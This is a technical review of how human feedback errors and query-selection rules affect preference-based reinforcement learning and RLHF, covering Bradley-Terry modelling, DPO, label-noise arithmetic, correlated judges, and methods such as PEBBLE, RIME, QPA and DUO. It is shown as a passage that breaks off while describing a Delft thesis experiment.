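# How feedback diversity and query selection affect learning from imperfect human teachers

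## How agents learn from human comparisons, and how teachers fail them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to raise its score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, where the designer would have to compute success from the robot's own sensors. Agents also tend to find loopholes in a careless formula. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define or demonstrate, so RLHF replaces the written formula with one learned from their judgements. *A Survey of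 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the idea to two groups that arrived at it independently in 2011. RLHF has since become a standard stage in training large language models.

A teacher is whoever supplies the judgements, or a stand-in such as a program that simulates a person or a language model that judges in a person's place. Teachers make slips, see only part of what happened, share prejudices and disagree about what is good. Researchers have tried widening the pool of teachers, in the hope that different people make different mistakes, and letting the learner choose its own questions, so that it learns more from a fixed number of answers. Whether either remedy works depends largely on the kind of mistake the teachers make.

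### The learning loop

Christiano and colleagues built the version of the method that most later work follows. The agent starts with a nearly random policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and acts in its environment. The system cuts recordings of this behavior into segments, which are clips of one to two seconds in these experiments, and shows a teacher pairs of them. For each pair, called a query, the teacher answers that one clip is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible, in which case the system drops the pair. The system then trains a neural network, called the reward model, to score clips in a way that matches all the answers so far, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can. The improved policy produces new clips to compare. These processes run at the same time, so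 the agent does not wait for the teacher.

The method needs few human answers. With 700 per task, agents came close to the results of training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical query. One of the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 queries in less than an hour. Collecting comparisons throughout training also matters. When the team collected them all at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

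Kaufmann and colleagues list several advantages of keeping the reward model separate from the policy, including that engineers can test it by itself and that the agent can practise on experience no teacher has labelled. But the policy's only information about its goal comes from the reward model, so any teacher's mistake that remains in the reward model becomes part of what the policy is trained to achieve.

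### From answers to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, the learner needs an assumption about how teachers choose. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option rises with the difference between the two options' scores. Write R(A) for the total reward in segment A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

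The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 the teacher guesses, and as β grows the teacher approaches perfect reliability. Suppose segment A is worth 3 and segment B is worth 2. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. If the two segments were worth the same, both teachers would choose at random. The model therefore assumes that people err more when the options are close in value.

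The reward model comes from running this formula backwards. Let y be 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B and ½ for a tie, and let P̂ be the reward model's own prediction. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all answers:

loss = −[ y·ln P̂(A preferred to B) + (1 − y)·ln P̂(B preferred to A) ]

If the model predicts a 73% chance that a teacher will choose A, the loss is 0.31 for an answer of "A" and 1.31 for an answer of "B", so surprising answers change the scores more. If 73 teachers in 100 choose A, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by 1, but if only 60 do, the best-fitting difference is 0.4. Less consistent answers therefore lead to fitted scores that are closer together. A careless teacher judging a clear difference and a careful teacher judging a slight one can produce the same data, because only the product of β and the difference affects the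 answers.

A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model almost never gets an easy comparison wrong, but people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which gives a 5% chance of error on even the most obvious pair.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reference model writes two answers to each prompt, a teacher marks the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The method starts from an exact formula for the best policy under a given reward and a penalty for straying from the reference model. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as a log-ratio between the trained model's probability for an answer and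 the reference model's. DPO uses this ratio as the score in the Bradley-Terry model, so the same cross-entropy loss trains the language model directly. (The β in the DPO formula is the strength of the penalty, not the teacher's reliability.) DPO is simpler to run than methods with a separate reward model, but it relies on the same assumption about how teachers choose.

### How teachers go wrong

The simplest flaw is random error, a slip or lapse of attention that is independent from one label to the next. Short-sightedness causes more regular errors, because a teacher who remembers the end of a clip better than its beginning will consistently underrate good starts. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers with each of these flaws for *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences.

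Other teachers judge well but have only a partial view. Christiano and colleagues borrowed robotics tasks that penalized large joint torques, but removed the penalty because people can't see torque in a video. In the game Qbert, their agent never got past the first level on human feedback, and they suspect that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to judge.

A shared bias is an error that all the teachers in a pool make in the same direction. It overlaps with the failings above. If every teacher is short-sighted or watches through the same badly placed camera, the pool has a shared bias, even though no teacher is prejudiced in the everyday sense.

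Finally, teachers may want different things. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from differences in expertise. Experts and novices who share a goal also share a right answer, which the learner can look for. But when goals differ, someone has to decide how to weigh them, which Freedman and colleagues regard as an open problem in social choice theory. Most systems make that decision implicitly by fitting a single reward model to everyone's answers. Freedman and colleagues note that three influential language model projects treated all their labels as if they came from one teacher, although the annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. In their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that one reliability figure per person may also be too crude,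 since the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and poor on others.

"Diversity" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one is little evidence about the others. Teacher diversity is how much the teachers in a pool differ in knowledge, viewpoint or values. Some researchers use the word for contradictory labels, where the same or similar pairs have received opposite answers. These contradictions may have nothing to do with differences among teachers, since identical teachers who all guess will often contradict one another and a very mixed pool can be unanimous. Diversity can also describe the queries. Lee and colleagues observe that an untrained agent acting at random produces clips too similar to be very informative, and their preferred method has the agent explore before its first query. On the four-legged walking task where they tested it, choosing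 later queries to cover many kinds of behaviour worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Why random errors cancel and shared errors do not

Random error is expensive, but money cures it. Take a reward model that ranks a share r of pairs wrongly, and test it on labels of which a random fraction p are flipped. It will seem wrong when the label is honest and the model errs, and also when the label is flipped and the model is right. Together these make

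(1 − p)·r + p·(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)·r

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the consequences of flipped labels. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of pairs and another on 30%. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the models appear to be wrong on 30% and 40%. The better model still comes out ahead, as it does at any flip rate p below one half, but the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which here shrinks it from 20 points to 10. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)².

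| Labels flipped | Signal left (1 − 2p) | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

At a 50% flip rate, the labels carry no information. Real projects probably fall in the upper half of the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, and the disagreement rates that Freedman and colleagues cite suggest a similar range. Two teachers who each err independently at rate p will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, so disagreement of 23% to 37% would correspond to flip rates of 13% to 25%. Learning at those rates would require two to four times as many labels. This calculation treats all disagreement as random error, and it misses errors the teachers share, because those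 produce no disagreement.

The same factor appears when the learner is a language model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives it for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. The researchers trained a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped at random, and an automatic sentiment classifier scored the results. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 out of 1 on these labels, compared with 0.99 on clean ones, and the corrected version brought the score back to 0.99. By the table's arithmetic, the 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which was apparently enough for such an easy task. The researchers had also removed the close calls from the data beforehand and given the correction a suitable flip rate, advantages that a project with human teachers does not have.

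A formula in *ROPO* (2024), another proposal for handling noisy preferences, shows why the uncorrected method suffers. Random flips pull every preference that DPO learns towards even odds. With a quarter of the labels flipped, DPO learns a true preference of 90% as 70%, so it still ranks the options correctly but with less confidence.

Asking several teachers about the same pair also reduces random error. If three independent teachers are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. Five reach 90% and nine reach 95%. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and it applies to non-human voters too. But voting takes more labels per item. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares a majority vote on every item with one label each on a larger number of items, and finds that both need nearly the same total number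 of labels, with voting needing slightly more.

If all five teachers are instead wrong on the same quarter of the pairs, their majority vote is right 75% of the time, the same as each teacher alone. Adding more teachers who make the same mistakes would not help. On a pair that misleads most people, a majority vote is less accurate than a single teacher. If each teacher independently has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five has a 32% chance.

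Teachers who never talk to one another can still fail to be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, argue that independence depends on the whole network of causes behind people's beliefs, including the evidence they all see. A set of lecture slides, *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of the economic advisers of 2007. Even if each had worked alone, they would have shared the same theories and the same reassuring bank balance sheets.

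Most pools lie somewhere between full independence and a common blind spot, and Kohli (2026) measured where one of them lies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The pool was nine language models from seven developers, all judging how one sentence bears on another, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

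k / [1 + (k − 1)·φ]

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best single member at 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. The test is hard because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree a good deal, which made up a third of the total, and the judges were models rather than people. But the nine came from different companies, and that variety added very little independence. A separate test on pairwise preferences gave almost the same figure, 2.0 votes.

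Agreement among teachers is therefore weak evidence of a correct label. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, accounts for this by keeping both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations for agreement as further judgements arrive.

The kind of error teachers make can matter more than the number of errors. If teachers flip 40% of their answers at random, an agent can still learn the right preferences, but it needs 25 times as many labels as it would from error-free teachers. If teachers instead always misjudge one kind of pair that makes up 5% of the total, the overall error rate looks low, but more labels from the same teachers will not correct the mistake. Adding different teachers can help if they don't make the same mistake.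 When errors are purely random, a varied pool has no advantage over more labels from similar teachers who are equally reliable.

### Choosing the questions

Random selection, the simplest way to pick queries, draws them uniformly from the available pairs. Active selection looks for the queries that will teach the learner most. It should help because many answers are predictable and, as Liu and colleagues note, queries with nearly certain outcomes contribute little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in an answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the teacher prefers A, and to the square of how much the two options differ in the features that the model scores. Other things equal, a comparison at even odds carries about 25 times the information of one at 99 to 1.

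To find informative pairs, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the teacher's answers so far. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the teacher's choice, and sent the teacher the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The group calls this method a crude approximation, and some tasks went better when they chose queries at random instead.

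One possible reason is that a learner can be uncertain in two ways. It may have seen too few answers about some kind of behaviour, and more labels will remove this epistemic uncertainty. Or the answers themselves may conflict, because the options are equally good or because the teachers guess or want different things. This uncertainty, called aleatoric, remains however many labels the learner collects. Questions with conflicting answers are not rare. Kohli's data include sentence pairs on which 100 annotators split almost evenly among the three possible answers.

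Selection rules based on entropy and on disagreement among reward models can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose three models put the chance that the teacher answers "A" at 10%, 50% and 90% for one pair, and all three put it at 50% for another. The average is 50% in both cases, so a rule based on entropy, which measures how close the average prediction is to even odds, ranks the two pairs equally. A rule based on the spread among the models picks the first pair, because the models agree that the second is a toss-up.

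Confusing the two can waste most of a query budget. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of pair, and 100 of them split the teachers evenly. The other 900 settle after a few answers each and drop down the ranking. The contested 100 stay at the top however many answers the teachers give, so from then on the entropy rule selects only those. Random selection would draw a tenth of its queries from them. Using an ensemble reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because reward models trained on different resamples of contradictory answers will also make different predictions. After 25 answers on an evenly split kind of pair, the share of "A" answers typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one resample to the next, compared with about 2 points for a kind that splits 99 to 1. The ensemble therefore still ranks the contested pairs higher, though the gap shrinks as answers accumulate.

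A result from Lee and colleagues seems to count against this worry, but their simulated teacher could report ties. On the four-legged walking task, selection by entropy or ensemble disagreement produced more tied pairs than random selection did, and the agents still ended with higher scores. The teacher accurately labeled nearly equal segments as ties, and one such label trains the reward model to score the two segments similarly. A pool of teachers who contradict one another gives "A" one time and "B" the next, so the reward model needs many labels to learn the same thing. The experiment shows that close calls are worth asking about when the teacher can report a tie, which is a good argument for giving human teachers that option.

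Active selection also fails when teachers share a bias. All the reward models in an ensemble learn from the same labels, so where the teachers make the same mistake, the models confidently predict the same wrong answer. The disagreement score for those pairs is near zero, so the system gives the pairs low priority for further queries.

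## Simulated teachers with one flaw at a time

To measure how much damage a teacher's mistakes do, an experimenter needs to know the right answers. This is rarely possible with human teachers, because what they want is what the reward model has to learn. For their 2021 benchmark, B-Pref, Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers instead. They took control tasks that already had a reward function, hid the function from the agent, and wrote a program that used it to answer queries. They could then add mistakes of a known kind at a known rate and score the trained agent with the hidden function. Researchers were still adapting these simulated teachers in 2026.

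### Six teachers from one program

The program adds up the hidden reward in each segment. If both totals are too low, it gives no answer. If they are nearly equal, it reports a tie. Otherwise it picks a segment using the Bradley-Terry formula, with a discount γ that can make the early part of a segment count for less. Finally, it reverses its answer with probability ε. Changing one setting at a time produces the six teachers.

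| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the segment with more reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of answers, however clear the pair |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines when both segments are poor |
| Undecided | Tie threshold above 0 | Reports a tie when the segments are nearly equal |
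| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the segment |

The two thresholds change as the agent learns, because each is set to a tenth of the current policy's average reward per segment. In the walking tasks a segment lasts 50 steps and an episode 1,000, so if the agent averages 600 points per episode, it averages 30 per segment and each threshold is 3. The short-sighted teacher discounts earlier steps so heavily that the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight and the first half carries 7%.

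Lee and colleagues used two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, one with a two-legged body (Walker) and one with a four-legged body (Quadruped). They also used two robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, pressing a button and sweeping a ball into a hole. Their main learning method was PEBBLE, from the same group, in which the agent explores before its first query and the system rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. They compared it with PrefPPO, their updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues.

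They ran every condition ten times with different seeds and reported the normalised return, which is the agent's true reward divided by that of an agent trained directly on the hidden function. An agent that earns 600 where the directly trained one earns 900 scores 0.67. On the arm tasks they reported the success rate instead. They summarised the ten runs with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters.

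### Wrong labels hurt, missing ones did not

Both learning methods did fairly well with the oracle, the skipping teacher and the undecided teacher, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, a teacher who skipped queries or reported ties was more useful than the oracle, who answered everything correctly.

Lee and colleagues published these results as plots. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later reran five of the six teachers and reported the numbers. The table gives their averages for PEBBLE over five runs. The first two columns show true reward per episode, out of a maximum of about 1,000, and the last two show success rates. Hammer is another arm task.

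| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Undecided | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 10% flipped | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| Mistaken, 20% flipped | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| Mistaken, 30% flipped | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

The advantage of ties and skips over perfect answers is not large compared with the spread between runs (the oracle's Quadruped agents had a standard deviation of 194), but it agrees with what Lee and colleagues saw in ten runs. A plausible cause is that the oracle gives the same label whether one clip barely beats the other or beats it by 30 points. Training on that label pushes the two scores apart either way, so the reward model learns large differences where there are almost none, which a tie or a skip prevents.

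Short-sightedness is a consistent error, so more labels do not remove it, but it did little harm here. Walking on two legs is repetitive, so the end of a segment probably looks much like its beginning. A consistent error only matters when it changes which segment the teacher prefers. The same teacher might do far more harm in a task where a good finish can follow a very bad start.

The stochastic teacher's poor results need a different explanation, because this teacher behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which used both teachers, compares their errors. The mistaken teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, which leaves labels that no reward function could account for. The stochastic teacher errs mainly on close pairs, and its answers still reflect the true reward on average. But close pairs are common early in training.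 A step in the walking tasks earns at most one point, and while the agent still earns very little, two of its clips may differ by a point or less. A teacher with β = 1 gets at least 27% of such pairs wrong.

According to the theory, each label should be worth 0.64 of a clean one if 10% of labels are flipped, and 0.36 if 20% are. Cheng and colleagues' results allow a check, because they also doubled the number of queries. On Button Press, 10,000 labels with 10% flipped should be equivalent to 6,400 clean ones, and 20,000 with 20% flipped should be equivalent to 7,200, so PEBBLE should do slightly better with the second set. However, it succeeded 93% of the time with the first and 26% with the second. Results on Walker and Quadruped were also worse with the second set, though by much less (749 against 656, and 292 against 212).

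So random errors can harm an agent's learning more than the arithmetic of flipped labels predicts. That arithmetic assumes a fixed collection of pairs and a learner that averages over the errors. But a neural network can memorise wrong labels, and in this setting a bad reward model also produces a bad policy, whose behaviour supplies the next clips for comparison. Cheng and colleagues observed part of this. When their agents moved from free exploration to learning from noisy answers, their performance dropped sharply and they lost much of what they had learned by exploring.

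Learning from a fixed set of recordings avoids the second problem, since the policy doesn't influence the data. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports tests of this kind on a one-legged hopping robot. A Bradley-Terry baseline scored 65 with 10% of labels wrong and 60 with 40% wrong, a much smaller decline than PEBBLE's. The task and method differ from PEBBLE's and the scores varied by more than 20 points between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the feedback loop causes PEBBLE's larger decline. The paper's own method, which scores behaviour by its similarity to preferred examples, fell from 84 to 66 over the same range.

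### Filtering out the errors

Lee and colleagues tried to limit the effect of wrong labels by training the reward model towards 95% confidence in each label instead of 100%, but gained almost nothing. A more direct remedy is to find the wrong labels and remove them. Cheng and colleagues built a filter, RIME, to find labels that contradict what the reward model has already learned.

The reasoning starts from the loss on correct labels. Suppose that it never exceeds 0.1. The model must then give every right answer a probability of at least 90%, which leaves less than 10% for the wrong one, so a wrong label would have a loss of at least 2.35. In general, if the loss on correct labels is at most ρ, the loss on a wrong one is at least

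−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

RIME estimates the bound ρ from the labels it kept at the last update and drops labels whose loss exceeds ρ plus a margin. The margin is wide at first and shrinks as training goes on, because clips of new behaviour can produce a high loss even when the label is right. If the reward model assigns a label a probability below 0.001, RIME reverses the label and returns it to the training data. Before the first query, the reward model also learns to predict the bonus that drives the agent's exploration, which makes the change to learning from a teacher less abrupt.

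With 2,000 queries on Quadruped, RIME scored 484 at 10% errors and 400 at 20%, while PEBBLE scored 292 and 171. At 30% errors the advantage disappeared (117 against 125), and RIME needed 4,000 queries to reach 301. RIME's filter has to learn what a normal label looks like from the same data it is cleaning. RIME failed at 45% errors on Walker and 40% on Cheetah, a running task, even with ten times as many labels.

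Cheng and colleagues also tried human teachers. Five students with no background in robotics taught a hopping robot to do backflips, each answering 100 queries for RIME and 100 for PEBBLE. The queries were mixed together so that the students didn't know which method each one was for. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert's reward function, yet the agents trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE's. Some of those contradictions may have been differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip, which the filter cannot distinguish from mistakes. If most of the teachers share a bias, the reward model will learn it, and a correct label from the one teacher without the bias will look like an error.

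Independent errors are also the easiest kind to filter. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips' content. One teacher errs when the clips look alike, and another errs on the pairs that the current reward model scores most similarly. At an overall error rate of 10%, content-dependent mistakes led to a lower average return than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, across three walking and running tasks with five runs each.

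The filter fails on near-equal pairs because the loss doesn't distinguish wrong labels from right ones. When the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.69 for either label. On Cheetah with 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 473 with random flips and 182 with errors on the near-equal pairs. At 40%, the scores were 309 and 2. On Walker, however, errors on near-equal pairs did less harm than random flips at most error rates. Li and colleagues also found that methods with no filter often did as well as RIME or better. These errors are also a problem for active selection, because a learner that selects the pairs with the most uncertain predictions sends this teacher the questions the teacher gets wrong.

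The overall error rate can therefore be a poor predictor of how much a teacher's errors harm learning. Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which read images as well as text, as teachers for the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest model was wrong on 46% of pairs, close to guessing, but mostly when the two images were nearly identical. The agent it taught ended with a return of −201, where zero is perfect, while an agent whose teacher made the same share of errors at random scored −2,237. A larger model was wrong on only 7% of pairs, but its agent scored −158, worse than the −22 achieved with random errors at the same rate. The result for the larger model comes from a single run.

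### Uncertain queries, varied queries and random ones

Lee and colleagues also used B-Pref to compare six rules for choosing queries on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs each. The rules included random selection, entropy, and disagreement among three reward models. Coverage selection chose pairs that differed from one another, measured by the distance between the body positions and movements they showed. Two hybrid rules first picked uncertain pairs, then chose a varied subset of them.

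Selecting queries by disagreement or entropy worked best. Selecting for coverage slowed the system down and did no better than random choice, and adding coverage to an uncertainty rule did no better than uncertainty alone. One likely reason is that the distance between movements has little to do with their value. For example, a four-legged robot can fall over in many ways, and a rule that rewards physical variety will select queries about all of them.

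This was one task with one learning method. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested more tasks and sometimes did better with random queries than with queries chosen by disagreement. They used 700 oracle labels and five runs per task for simulated robots, and 5,500 labels and three runs for Atari games. The oracle never erred, so teacher mistakes cannot explain why random queries sometimes did better.

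More recent evidence also suggests that query selection has a small effect. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for teachers with conflicting preferences, draws its queries at random by default. Selecting them by entropy from a pool ten times larger brought a modest gain. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered considerably more than which segments it contained.

### Asking about behaviour the agent has left behind

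A query can greatly improve the reward model without helping the policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a task in which a point had to travel from one corner of a square to the other. The oracle answered eight queries in total, about five-step segments. When PEBBLE chose queries from its stored experience, either at random or by disagreement, its queries were mostly about parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. The answers improved the reward model for those parts, but the policy needed guidance about the parts it was visiting now.

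Their remedy was to take queries only from the agent's most recent behaviour, usually the last ten episodes, and to choose among those at random. A short derivation supports the idea. If the reward model is wrong by ε on average over the situations that the policy visits, the resulting error in the policy's estimate of long-run reward is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is now the agent's discount on future reward and α is the error from estimating long-run reward imperfectly. With γ = 0.99, as in these experiments, a small error in the reward can grow a hundredfold. Errors in places that the policy never visits do not enter the formula.

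The full method, QPA, also gives recent experience extra weight in training the policy and cuts each labelled pair into twenty shorter ones. Over five runs with 100 oracle queries on Walker, QPA averaged 803 and PEBBLE 389. With 1,000 queries on Quadruped, the averages were 670 and 491, but both had standard deviations of about 300. The two extra changes account for part of the gain. When Hu and colleagues added only the query rule to PEBBLE, performance rose considerably on three walking and running tasks. Performance fell when they let QPA draw 20% or 50% of its queries from older experience.

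PEBBLE used disagreement selection in these comparisons, so random selection from a more suitable pool outperformed active selection from PEBBLE's pool. This may explain much of the inconsistency in the earlier results. Ranking pairs by uncertainty can help when stored experience resembles current behaviour, but otherwise it can favour unfamiliar behaviour that no longer matters.

### DUO: relevant, uncertain and not redundant

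*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines relevance with the two criteria that Lee and colleagues tested, and narrows the candidates in three stages.

DUO first selects episodes for relevance. For every stored episode, it adds up the log-probabilities that the current policy assigns to the actions taken. It never selects episodes that score below average, and it selects the others with probability proportional to how far above average they score. Unlike QPA's rule, this one can select an old episode if the agent would still behave that way. DUO then cuts the selected episodes into segments and pairs them at random.

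The second stage measures epistemic uncertainty, the part that more labels can remove. DUO discards any pair on which all three reward models favour the same segment, then ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. If the models give segment A chances of 55%, 75% and 95%, DUO discards the pair because the models differ only in confidence. It keeps a pair with predictions of 20%, 70% and 90%, which has a gap of 70 points. It also keeps a pair with predictions of 45%, 50% and 55%, but ranks it near the bottom because the gap is only 10 points.

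The last stage removes near-duplicates. For each remaining pair, DUO lists the difference in predicted reward between the two segments at every step, and a standard clustering algorithm groups pairs whose lists are similar. The teacher sees one pair from each group. This measures variety in predicted reward, whereas the coverage rule in B-Pref measured variety in movement, so pairs that show many different ways of falling over may end up in the same group.

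The experiments with a perfect teacher covered three walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. DUO beat PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on most of these tasks, but did slightly worse than QPA on Cheetah. On the door-opening task, all the methods performed equally well by the end, but DUO had used only about 2,760 queries, while the others had used nearly all the queries they were allowed.

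Part of DUO's advantage came from timing. Because it drops redundant pairs, it asks fewer questions per session and its budget lasts longer into training. When Feng and colleagues stretched the other methods' schedules on Quadruped to match, all of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of DUO's three stages, which select for relevance, uncertainty and variety, made it worse.

With B-Pref's flawed teachers, DUO still outperformed nearly all the other methods on Quadruped, but it did slightly worse than QPA with the mistaken teacher. The results on Walker were similar. A possible reason is that wrong labels create disagreement among the reward models, so DUO keeps selecting pairs that the teacher has already mislabelled. QPA picks at random from recent behaviour, so it does not favour those pairs. The difference fits the general problem that active selection has with contradictory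 answers.

One human teacher, already familiar with the task, also answered 150 queries for each method to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The DUO agent succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand. The ten evaluations show that the trained DUO agent was reliable, but with only one teacher, they are little evidence of how well the method would work with others.

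### When relevant queries are hard to answer

A drawback of asking only about current behaviour is that the clips look alike once the policy has settled into a consistent pattern. Hu and colleagues noticed this when they made their pool of recent episodes very small. Their oracle could still distinguish the clips, but a person might not be able to.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tested this weakness with a variant of B-Pref's undecided teacher that gives inconsistent answers, instead of reporting a tie, when two segments are nearly equal. Existing methods had coped well with reported ties but did substantially worse with this teacher. QPA's good result with the mistaken teacher therefore does not carry over to this one. The mistaken teacher is equally likely to flip its answer on any query, whereas this teacher's errors occur on the similar pairs that a narrow policy generates.

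The alternative trains several agents at once. One agent maximises only the learned reward. The others also receive a bonus for behaving in ways that a classifier can tell apart, but only while their predicted reward stays close enough to the first agent's. Pairs from different agents are easier to judge, and the agents together cover behaviour that a single agent would miss. On walking and navigation tasks, this approach was considerably more robust to the inconsistent teacher.

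Driss and colleagues also tried to get variety from an ensemble by giving each agent its own reward model to maximise. The reward models turned out so similar that the agents behaved much like a single QPA agent. Any selection rule based on ensemble disagreement can run into the same problem, since nearly identical models will agree even where their predictions are unreliable. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) summarises PPE, a 2025 method that takes a middle course. PPE sends the agent into thinly explored regions close to its current policy and mixes familiar with unfamiliar behaviour in its queries.

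### One flaw, one teacher, one true reward

Changing one setting at a time lets an experimenter identify which flaw caused the damage. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single setting matches a real person, and their program can combine several. Combinations could matter, because a short-sighted teacher who also guesses on close pairs would err most on clips with similar endings, even if their beginnings were very different. The program reads the hidden reward directly, so none of its teachers misses anything that happens in a clip.

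The mistaken teacher's 10% error rate is at least reasonable. In Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Flipping 11% of the labels would in theory have that effect, although they note that disagreement between contractors and uneven labelling may also have contributed. The students who taught backflips contradicted the expert's reward function almost four times as often.

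A bigger restriction is that every answer in B-Pref comes from one teacher with one reward function. Adding a second mistaken teacher would only add more labels with the same error rate, and the two teachers could not have different preferences. Two papers from 2026 begin to relax these restrictions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* gives each simulated user its own priorities and adapts B-Pref's flaws to users who approve or reject one clip at a time. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* uses pools of four teachers, three with β = 1 and a fourth who either guesses (β = 0) or tends to pick the worse option (β = −1).

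On clear-cut pairs, the pool with the contrary teacher gets about a quarter of its labels wrong, roughly the error rate at which PEBBLE failed with a single mistaken teacher. But the contrary teacher makes all of these errors, so a learner that records who gave each answer could detect that this teacher is usually wrong and reverse its labels, making them as informative as the others'. A filter such as RIME cannot do this because it checks each label separately and ignores who gave it.

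## Contradictory feedback in three control tasks: the Delft experiment

Active selection may work well with a reliable teacher but fail with one who gives contradictory answers. In *The Human Factor*, Páez Franco (2024) tested this by varying the amount of contradiction in the answers and how the learner chose its queries. The study was a small bachelor's thesis project at Delft University of Technology. Its 108 training runs took four to five hours each on one computer, or about three weeks in total.

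### Three tasks and six levels of conflict

The tasks come from Gymnasium, a public collection of test environments. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum up and holds it upright. In Lunar Lander, it lands a spacecraft by choosing among four actions at every step. Bipedal Walker is the hardest of the three, because the agent receives 24 sensor readings and controls four joints to make a two-legged robot walk in a straight line.

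A program simulates the teacher, much as in B-Pref. It adds up the true reward in each of two clips of about 100 steps and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate μ, the probability of preferring the first clip. It then has a probability p of replacing μ with 1 − μ. Páez Franco calls p the level of conflict and tests values of 0%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

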